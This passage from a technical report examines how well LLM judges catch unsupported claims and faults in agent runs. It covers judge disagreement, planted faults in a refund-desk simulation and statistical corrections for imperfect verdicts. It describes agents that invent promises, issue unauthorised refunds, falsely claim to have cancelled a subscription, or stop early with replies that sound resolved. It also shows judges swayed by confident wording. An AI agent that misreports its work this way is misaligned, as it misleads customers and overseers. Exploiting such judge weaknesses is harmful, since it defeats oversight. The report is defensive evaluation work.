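Gemini's measured sensitivity of 100% is probably too high. The researchers chose the claims so that Gemini had flagged about half of them, which left only about 50 that it had passed. The annotator found no errors among those 50, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be up to about 6%. If Gemini flags one claim in ten in normal use, a 6% error rate among the claims it passes would reduce its sensitivity to about 63%.

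*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, as judges of answers paired with a reference text. The models were right on 94% to 100% of the supported answers. On partly supported answers, accuracy depended heavily on the method. In one dataset, the judges were 14.5 to 33 percentage points more accurate when they assessed the answer as a whole than when they split it into parts.

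That is some evidence against the advice to check claims one at a time. One possible reason is that an answer can fall short of a reference by leaving something out, which checking the claims it does make won't reveal. The labels are also debatable. The author relabelled 60 answers and disagreed with the dataset on nine. In all nine, the dataset's label was "partly supported" and the author's was "supported".

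Judges can differ widely in how many of the same claims they count as supported. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models backed up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, and several judges rated how well the quotes supported the claims. The table compares two of the judges.

| Model that wrote the claims | Claims | Fully supported, according to GPT-5 mini | According to Grok 4.3 | Unsupported or contradicted, according to GPT-5 mini | According to Grok 4.3 |
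|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 67.6% | 53.6% | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 195 | 44.1% | 39.0% | 23 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 38.9% | 29.6% | 3 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 621 | 35.9% | 27.9% | 6 | 59 |

Grok 4.3 rejected 17 times as many of Gemini's claims as GPT-5 mini did, but both judges ranked the four models in the same order by share of fully supported claims.

The newest models also disagree. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), which trains models to investigate cases and decide when to close them, used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 to judge responses to the same 50 requests. GPT-6 Sol marked 70% of the responses as overstated, and Sonnet 5 marked 28%. They gave the same verdict on only half, which is barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.15). Grok 4.7 agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 86% and with Sonnet 5 on 56%.

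Training the models reduced the overstatement rate by 48 points according to both judges, from 100% to 52% with GPT-6 Sol and from 58% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Comparing two versions of an agent with the same judge can therefore be very informative, but switching judges between versions could create or hide a difference of about 40 points.

### Paired discrimination

One way to find out which of two disagreeing judges is right is to plant errors in correct runs, so that the right verdict is known in advance. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script that always follows the desk's procedure produced the clean runs. To make each faulty run, a program made one change to a clean run and replayed it, so the later tool results were real outputs of the simulation. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each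 of six faults.

One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Another read the whole run and was instructed to check every step. Both used the model Qwen2.5 14B.

The obvious way to score them is by sensitivity, the share of faulty runs they flag. But a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with its "clean parent", the run it came from. *Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents it flags:

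$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $f_i$ is 1 if the judge flags the faulty run in pair $i$ and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is the same for the clean parent. A perfect judge scores +1. A judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0, however many faults it flags.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: flagged | $\Delta$ | Step-checking judge: flagged | $\Delta$ |
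|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Issued a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped before finishing the task | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
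| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the refunds for the wrong amount, but it can't have detected the error in any of them, because the reply was identical to the one in the clean run. The rate was high because the judge flagged many replies about refunds, and wrong-amount faults could only occur in runs with a refund. It also flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs with a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed the case to a person because the return was too late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else.

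Each faulty run has to be compared with its own parent, because subtracting the overall false alarm rate can still overstate a judge's skill. The reply-only judge flagged 33% of all clean runs, and subtracting that from its rate on wrong amounts would give it 43 points of apparent skill when the real figure is zero.

Mohammadi also tested a smaller model (Llama 3.1 8B), a majority vote over three runs of the step-checking judge, and a program with eight fixed rules.

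| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge, 14B | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Step-checking judge, 14B | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Step-checking judge, 8B | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Majority of three step-checking runs, 14B | 84.3% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |

The 8B judge had the highest sensitivity, but it flagged every clean run. The 14B step-checking judge had no false alarms, but with only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

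A developer can use the same method to test a judge that looks for unsupported claims. For order 1182, the clean answer could be "Your $84.50 order has shipped", and the faulty one could add an unsupported date, "Your $84.50 order shipped on 5 March". A good judge passes the first and flags the second. A judge that flags both may be flagging answers about orders whether or not the history supports them.

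### Invented promises

The step-checking judge caught every fault in the agent's tool calls, but only 9 of the 50 invented promises in the agent's replies (last row of the fault table). This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to check support. The judge's instructions did include the rule that a reply may assert "only what the observations support".

Each invented promise was one of four fixed sentences. The judge flagged the sentence about an apology voucher 8 out of 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 times combined. In one run, the agent said it had also cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A keyword search of the judge's explanations for the 41 missed promises suggests that it discussed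 the reply in 39 of them, and that it mentioned the invented sentence but accepted it in at least 11.

The two 14B judges differed in both their input and their task. To separate the effects, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of input and task, and included the clean run from which each faulty run was made.

| What the judge read | Its task | Clean runs flagged | $\Delta$, faults that left the reply unchanged | $\Delta$, invented promises |
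|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.18 |

A judge needs to see the agent's steps to detect a fault that doesn't show in the reply, but what the judge is asked to assess also matters. When it had all the steps but was asked to judge only the reply, it still caught every refund with a wrong amount or a missing eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent used the wrong tool.

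None of the four combinations was good at finding invented promises, and the gap between +0.26 and +0.18 could be due to chance. None made the judge list the reply's claims and look for evidence for each, and Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply. Such a check seems likely to help, since the judge apparently noticed some of the invented sentences without comparing them with the tool results.

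These are small models from 2024, much weaker than the ones companies can now use as judges. Sanayei and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 Sol convert to a paired discrimination of −0.17 for a judge that read only the response, +0.71 for the same judge with the full trace, and +0.95 for their own system, Sauron. So a much stronger model still needs to see the trace, but the 18% figure for invented promises may not apply to it. That figure is also based on only four sentences.

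Planted faults can be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model run the support desk for 60 cases, then used the rules and a check of the outcome to identify 13 faulty runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of them, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. Most of the natural early stops ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, while the planted ones ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you."

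### Larger models on research runs

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models as judges on pairs of runs by research agents. Each pair consisted of a clean run and a copy in which a language model had inserted one error, confirmed by two annotators. The judge scored the two runs separately and succeeded only if it gave the clean one a higher score.

| Judge | Errors in reasoning | Errors in tool use | Errors in the final report |
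|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |

These figures are very low, but ties count as failures. A judge that gives both runs 4 out of 5 fails the pair, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that the judge did worse than a coin toss. The judges were also rating overall quality, and one bad sentence in a long report may not lower that rating. Checking whether the evidence supports a particular claim is easier.

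GPT-5.4 succeeded on 90.9% of the pairs with an error in the structure of tool use, but only 37.0% of those with a groundedness error, the kind closest to an unsupported claim. No model succeeded on more than 52% of the groundedness pairs.

### AgentHallu's low scores

Liu and colleagues had 13 models label the 693 runs in AgentHallu as hallucinated or clean. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score of 70.2, compared with 48.5 for random guessing. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and the scores here average the F1 for hallucinated runs and the F1 for clean runs. GPT-5 labeled 70.6% of the runs correctly, compared with the 64% that would be correct if every run were labeled hallucinated.

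This accuracy may not be typical of support checking, partly because of how the researchers chose the runs. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B label each run and name the step responsible for any hallucination, then dropped every run on which all four agreed. This removed most of the easy cases. The same four models are also among the 13 that the benchmark scores.

The effect could be large. Suppose the four models agree on 600 of 1,000 runs and judge 95% of those correctly, while GPT-5 judges 70% of the other 400 correctly. GPT-5's accuracy would then be 70% on the benchmark but 85% on all 1,000 runs.

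The other reason is that the labels mark answers that are wrong rather than answers that are unsupported. A judge that checks for support would therefore be scored as wrong when it correctly passes a mistake that the agent copied from a tool result.

The models were worse at finding where a run went wrong, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 41.1%. The five commercial models averaged only 11.6% when the cause was a mistake in tool use, such as a wrong argument or a missing call. People found this difficult too. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases, compared with 98.9% for whether the run contained a hallucination.

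A developer can therefore use the judge's choice of step as a place to start looking, but shouldn't rely on it to assign blame. Finding unsupported claims in an answer is a different and probably easier task, because the judge doesn't have to work out cause and effect.

### Comparisons with human reviewers

Badave and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 224 runs from Trajel, their dataset of agents that monitor industrial equipment.

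| | Human found a hallucination | Human found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the run | 141 | 36 |
| Judge passed the run | 12 | 35 |

The judge flagged 92% of the hallucinated runs, but also 51% of the clean ones. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.855 for the hallucinated runs, only slightly above the 0.812 that flagging every run would have scored. Cohen's kappa was only 0.456.

The judge often mistook simple repetition for hallucination, which caused some of its false alarms. It also sometimes flagged an agent for correctly reporting that a tool had failed.

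Its sensitivity also varied with the type of error. It identified 82% of the procedural errors, such as skipping a required step, and 77% of the factual ones, but only 4 of the 21 logical errors and 3 of the 17 referential ones. The paper defines a referential error as a reference to something that appears nowhere earlier in the run, so these errors are very close to unsupported claims.

The judge's prompt partly explains that result. It describes referential errors as references to "entities, systems, or tools that do not exist", which wouldn't cover a made-up result from a real sensor. It also has fields for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate field for the tool results. Unless one of those fields included the tool results, the judge couldn't have checked claims against them.

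The human labels have weaknesses too. Only one person reviewed each run, so we can't tell how often two reviewers would have disagreed. The paper describes the review as blind, but the file for each run included the judge's verdict, which reviewers were told to ignore at first. If some of them looked, the real agreement between the judge and the reviewers is lower than reported.

In LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues had three legal experts review 1,395 of their judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the experts on 86.9% of them, while the experts agreed with each other on 95.1%, so difficult cases can't explain all of the judge's disagreements with the experts.

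That judge also had more help than a support judge normally gets. For each case, it had a checklist based on the correct answer and answered a yes/no question about each possible error. Its 86.9% agreement with the experts is also less impressive if most of the answers are "no". According to the judge, the agents made between 26% and 36% of the substantive legal errors that could apply to a case. If the experts' sample was similar, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 70% of the time.

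### Known causes of error

GPT-5 found the step responsible for the hallucination in 40.3% of AgentHallu runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Some of this drop is inevitable because a longer run has more steps to choose from. But the models also got worse at judging whether a run contained a hallucination, which is a yes/no question regardless of the run's length.

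Judging a run in smaller pieces can help. When GPT-5 received the AgentHallu runs one step at a time, its accuracy at finding the hallucinated step rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Its F1 score for detecting whether a run contained a hallucination fell slightly, from 70.2 to 68.5. Wang and colleagues found larger gains on reasoning errors when models judged individual steps. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%.

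Some errors only show up across the whole run, and the judges in that study were better at noticing an off-topic report when they read the run in full. Reading the full run probably also helps judges check claims that something does not exist.

**Confident wording.** Advani found that judges rated customer service runs as more likely to be complete when the agent's closing message sounded successful, regardless of what had happened. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640. In a small follow-up test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20% to 25% of the verdicts.

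A support judge needs the closing message because it contains the claims. But the code that calls the judge can extract the claims first and then present each one without the reassuring language around it. This should reduce the effect, though Advani didn't test it.

A judge may pass an unsupported claim because it learned in training that the claim is true. None of the experiments above isolates this possible cause of error. A developer could measure it with pairs of answers that differ only in whether an unsupported claim is true. For example, suppose the only evidence is a search result that calls Python a programming language. One answer adds that Python first appeared in 1991, which is true, and the other says 1994. The search result supports neither date, so a judge that follows a strict rule should flag both. If it flags 1994 much more often, it is using what it learned about Python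 in training.

The risk is smaller for private records, although a judge may still find a plausible shipping date easy to accept.

**Leniency towards the same model.** Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Mohammadi, found that language models recognise and favour their own text, but this doesn't establish that they also overlook their own unsupported claims. In Mohammadi's 60 natural runs, the same model was both agent and judge, and it missed 7 of the 13 faulty runs. Leniency could explain these misses, but so could a kind of early stop that appeared in those runs and not among the planted faults. Comparing the natural runs with the planted faults therefore can't separate the two explanations. A developer could test for leniency by giving the same answers to judges from two model families and checking whether each judge misses more errors in answers from its own family.

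**Variation between runs.** Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model, prompt and settings on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge gave the same verdict on only 289 of 400 runs. Its sensitivity to the four faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. The step-checking judge, which had access to the relevant evidence, repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts.

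Repeating a judgment can show which verdicts are unstable, but it doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. The majority vote across three runs missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases no run had flagged the promise. It also took three times as long as a single run. Flagging an answer if any of the three runs did would have raised the share of invented promises caught from 16% to 36% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%.

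## Estimating a hallucination rate from imperfect verdicts

If a judge flags 8% of an agent's answers, the share that contain hallucinations is probably not 8%, because the judge flags some supported answers and misses some unsupported ones. Suppose 65 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. On average, it would flag 52 of those 65 answers and about 28 of the other 935, so it would flag 8% of all answers when 6.5% contain an unsupported claim.

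| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Supported answers | 28 | 907 | 935 |
| All answers | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 8% of the answers, but the true rate is 6.5%, because its 28 false alarms outnumber its 13 misses. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is about 13%. The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this crossover point for any judge and note that most evaluations report the raw rate with no confidence interval.

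### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $f$ the flagged rate, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. The flagged answers are the unsupported ones that the judge catches plus the supported ones that it wrongly flags:

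$$f = s_e h + (1-s_p)(1-h).$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{f + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}.$$

With the numbers above, $h = (0.08 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.05/0.77$, or about 6.5%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 8% and the sensitivity at 0.80.

| Specificity | Estimated hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.9% |
| 0.97 | 6.5% |
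| 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.90 | −2.9% |

At a specificity of 0.92, the judge would flag 8% of the answers even if the agent never hallucinated, so an observed flagged rate of 8% gives an estimated hallucination rate of zero. At a specificity of 0.90, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a real rate. A negative estimate means that either the flagged rate is unusually low by chance or the specificity is wrong for these answers.

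Sensitivity matters much less here. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 6.5% to 5.7%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the false alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the hallucination example, the false alarm rate of 3% is more than a third of the measured 8%, so the correction applies.

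A judge that raises many false alarms can still give a useful estimate of the error rate when errors are common. *SALUS* (2026) looks for errors in benchmarks that test whether models can write database queries. Its checker had a false alarm rate of 11%, and the corrected error rate for one benchmark was about 39% (95% interval 33% to 45%).

### Precision when hallucinations are rare

Someone who reviews the flags cares about precision, the share of flags that are correct:

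$$\text{precision} = \frac{s_e h}{s_e h + (1-s_p)(1-h)}.$$

In the example it is 52 out of 80, or 65%. It falls as hallucinations get rarer, even if the judge stays the same.

Mohammadi calculated what the step-checking judge's precision would be if 5% of live runs were faulty. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, and at that rate its precision would be 1.00. At 3.6%, the upper limit for the false-alarm rate, it would flag about 43 of the 50 faulty runs in every 1,000 and about 34 of the 950 clean ones, so its precision would be only 0.55. The reply-only judge's precision would be 0.09.

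Measured precision also drops when a checker moves to data with a smaller share of true cases. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's flags were 100% and 91% correct on two datasets where most items were true cases. On a third, where 10.5% of items were true cases, 18.3% of its flags were correct. The formula had predicted 17.7%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for made-up citations, estimates that the best independent tool would reach about 16% precision if 2% of citations were made up.

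The problem can make a judge useless in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that 21 judges for an educational product produced 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. After the developers recalibrated the judges, 43 of 88 flags were correct.

Low precision doesn't prevent a good estimate of the overall rate, provided the developer knows the judge's error rates accurately.

### How wide the interval is

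In practice, a developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. If the judge has checked $n$ unlabelled answers, and the labelled sample contains $m_u$ unsupported and $m_s$ supported answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{h^2 s_e(1-s_e)}{m_u} + \frac{(1-h)^2 s_p(1-s_p)}{m_s}\right].$$

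The uncertainty in the estimated hallucination rate comes from the flagged rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity, because all three are estimated from samples. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 10,000 answers. In separate tests, it flagged 80 of 100 unsupported answers (sensitivity) and passed 194 of 200 supported ones (specificity). The 95% interval for the hallucination rate is then roughly 3.5% to 9.5%. If the sensitivity and specificity were treated as exact, the interval would be 5.8% to 7.2%.

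About 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so running the judge on more answers would barely narrow the interval. Labelling 1,000 supported answers would narrow it to about 4.9% to 8.1%.

A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

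The simple formula also breaks down when the judge makes no errors on the labelled sample. With 0 false alarms in 100, the estimated specificity is 1, so the third term is zero and the uncertainty about false alarms disappears from the interval. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group, which turns 100 out of 100 into 101 out of 102. (They count a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity is what this report calls specificity.)

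Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the hallucination rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of answers the judge would flag if the rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. For a limit of 10%, the example judge would flag $0.03 + 0.77 \times 0.10 = 10.7\%$ of answers. With the same 300 labels and a 5% risk of wrongly approving the agent, the margin is about 2 points. This lowers the threshold to about 8.7%, so an agent with 8% of its answers flagged passes.

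### Building the labelled sample

When hallucinations are rare, the sample needs more supported answers than unsupported ones. In the notation used here, the allocation rule from Lee and colleagues is

$$\frac{m_s}{m_u} \approx \frac{1-f}{f}\sqrt{\frac{1-s_p}{1-s_e}}.$$

For the example judge, this gives about 4.5 supported answers for each unsupported one. A developer who can label 300 answers would aim for about 245 supported and 55 unsupported, which gives an interval of ±2.8 percentage points. An even split would give ±3.4 points.

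A random sample of 300 live answers would contain only about 20 unsupported ones. The obvious way to find more is to label extra answers that the judge flagged, but this distorts the error rates unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose the judge has flagged 800 of 10,000 answers, and people label 100 of the flagged ones and 500 of the passed ones:

| | Unsupported | Supported | Each label represents |
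|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged answers | 65 | 35 | 8 answers |
| 500 passed answers | 7 | 493 | 18.4 answers |

Counting the labels directly gives a sensitivity of 65/72, or 90%, and a specificity of 493/528, or 93%. With these values, the correction gives a hallucination rate of 1.6%. Weighting each label by the number of answers it represents gives the correct sensitivity of 80%, specificity of 97% and hallucination rate of 6.5%.

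A sample made up only of flagged answers is worse still, because it contains none of the judge's misses. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) measured agreement between a judge and people, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.04 on cases the judge had flagged and 0.42 on a random sample.

Planting errors is an easy way to get unsupported answers, but it can lead to an overestimate of the judge's sensitivity. If a judge flagged 8% of answers and had a specificity of 0.97, using Mohammadi's detection rate for planted early stops (44 of 50) as its sensitivity would give an estimated hallucination rate of 5.9%. Using the rate for natural early stops (6 of 13) would give 11.6%.

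At least two people should label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but in seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. A single labeller would have missed some of these defects, and each one the judge caught would have counted as a false alarm.

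The labellers need the text that the agent received and a written rule for borderline claims. For order 1182, the rule has to settle whether "14 rows read" supports "14 orders". If one labeller accepts the claim and another rejects it, the judge's measured error rate will partly reflect who labelled which answer. When a new kind of borderline claim appears, the developer should extend the rule to cover it and recheck earlier labels.

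Training examples can also affect how people label. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images and got feedback on some of them. When the rare class made up 50% of the feedback images instead of 20%, they missed fewer rare cases but raised more false alarms, which brought the two kinds of error closer to equal.

The labels must also use the same unit as the rate. A judge's sensitivity to individual unsupported claims can't be used to correct the share of *answers* it flags, because an answer with three unsupported claims gives the judge three chances to flag it. If the unit is the claim, the interval should also account for claims from the same answer tending to be right or wrong together. One method is to recalculate the rate many times on random draws of whole answers.

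If the judge model or its prompt changes, the developer can run the new judge on the same labelled answers and recalculate its error rates. New labels are necessary only if someone used the old ones to tune the prompt. A new version of the agent needs new labels because it may make mistakes that are harder or easier for the judge to spot. Live traffic can also change without a new release, so Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to people.

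### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a newer method that doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The developer labels a random sample of live answers, subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on that sample, and then subtracts the difference from the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 8% of all answers. On the labelled sample it flags 9%, while people find hallucinations in 7%. The judge's rate is 2 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 6%.

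A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate instead and applies only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat{h} = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all answers} - \text{judge's rate on the sample}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is smaller for a less informative judge. For the example judge it is about 0.6, so the estimate is $7\% + 0.6 \times (8\% - 9\%) = 6.4\%$.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled answers are a random sample of the same data. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, with 300 randomly chosen labelled answers and 10,000 others that only the judge has checked.

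| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 points |
| PPI | ±2.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 points |

With a random sample, Rogan–Gladen is therefore slightly worse than ignoring the judge and reporting the human rate. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and found none accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

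Even PPI++ can't replace most of the human labels unless the judge is very good. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses $R^2$, the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts, to calculate how many human labels are needed. If $R^2$ is 0.70, then 65 human labels and 2,000 judge verdicts give as precise an estimate as 200 human labels alone. Matching that precision takes at least $1-R^2$ of the 200 labels, or 60, however many verdicts the judge adds. The example judge has an $R^2$ of only about 0.49, because hallucinations are rare and a third of its flags are wrong, so it could save at most about half of the human labels.

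### When the corrections fail

PPI needs a labelled sample with the same hallucination rate as live traffic. Suppose the developer deliberately collected unsupported answers, so they make up half of the labelled sample. The example judge would flag 41.5% of that sample, 8.5 points below the human-labelled rate of 50%. PPI would add those 8.5 points to the 8% of live answers that the judge flags and give an estimate of 16.5%, when the true rate is 6.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 6.5%, because it uses only the judge's separate error rates on supported and unsupported answers. The main reason to choose Rogan–Gladen is that a developer can reuse the labels as the hallucination rate changes from week to week.

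That reuse is safe only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a case where they don't. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, but the standard correction used one pair of error rates for both models and put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, with an interval that excluded the true 4.8.

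The same could happen to a developer who compares two versions of an agent with one set of labels. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each version and reporting them with intervals, alongside the size of the labelled sample and the correction method. A low value of $s_e + s_p - 1$ is a warning sign because the correction divides by it, which greatly magnifies small errors in the other inputs when it is close to zero. The value is 0.77 for the example judge but was only 0.09 for the judge on Gemma's biology answers.

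A correction based only on verdicts cannot help if the judge flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automatic check passed every one, but human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is then zero or less, whatever the true rate is. The judge's notes often described problems of this kind, but the developers had connected the pass/fail result only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

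## Matching names and figures against tool results with code

Some unsupported claims contain a value that a program can look up. In the answer about order 1182, for example, the total of $1,210 doesn't occur in any tool result, and a few lines of code can establish that without a judge. The simplest code check has three steps:

1. Extract the identifiers, amounts, dates and names from the answer.
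2. Normalise them, so that "$1,210" and "1210.00" count as the same value.
3. Search the tool results for each one and flag any that are missing.

This check is fast and reports the exact value it couldn't find. But it only tests whether a value appears in the tool results, and a value can appear there without supporting the claim.

### A published check

Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, published the full rules of such a check, for tests that developers run before they release a new version of an agent. It extracts three kinds of string from the answer:

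- identifiers made of capital letters, a hyphen and digits, such as "SKU-42"
- quotations of at least three characters
- whole numbers with at least two digits

The answer fails if any of these strings is missing from the combined text of the tool results.

These rules correctly fail the answer about order 1182 but miss some of its errors. The number pattern splits "$84.50" into 84 and 50 and finds both in the lookup result. It finds 14 in the script's result. It reads "$1,210" as 210, because the comma splits off the 1, and a single digit is too short to count. No tool result contains 210, so the answer fails. The check never looks for "Friday". It also skips "5 March", because 5 has only one digit. If the agent had invented 18 March instead, the check would have found 18 inside the order number, 1182.

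A developer can fix this by comparing whole values of the same type, such as dates with dates and amounts with amounts. The check would then find $84.50 and 14 but not 5 March, Friday or $1,210, which matches the judge's verdicts on all five claims.

On 55 invented cases, the AgentTrustCI check caught all ten faults that Gupta designed for it and raised no false alarms on 25 sound cases. It took an average of 2.5 microseconds per case. Gupta wrote both the cases and the rules, so the test shows that the code works as intended but not how many real errors it would catch.

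### Different ways to write the same value

A check that compares text literally will flag many correct values. *FAITH* (2025), a test of how models handle financial tables, gives the example of "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion". It converts both to the same base value and keeps lists of equivalent unit names, such as "$", "USD" and "dollars".

Poor normalisation can also distort comparisons between systems. *Hybrid Generative-Tagging Decoding for Efficient Product Attribute-Value Extraction* (2026) compared two systems that extract facts from product descriptions. A check that ignored case and punctuation flagged 3.0% of one system's values and 1.3% of the other's. But the second system copied many values word for word, while the first often rewrote them, for instance by changing "AC 100-240V" to "100-240V AC" or adding a correct conversion from pounds to kilograms. The researchers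 therefore audited 250 flagged cases by hand to estimate the real rates. The same bias would favour an agent that copies its tool results over one that rewrites them for the customer.

When the code allows for rounding, it should accept a figure that is less precise than the evidence but not one that is more precise. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts solar cell measurements from papers and searches the original text for each value. It accepts an extracted efficiency of 21.3% if the paper contains "21.30", "0.213" or "21%". Accepting "21%" is too lenient, since a paper that only gives 21% doesn't support 21.3%.

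Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, use a better rule to trace numbers in papers written by AI research agents. If the paper gives a value $v$ with $d$ decimal places, a value $u$ in the agent's files matches it when

$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}.$$

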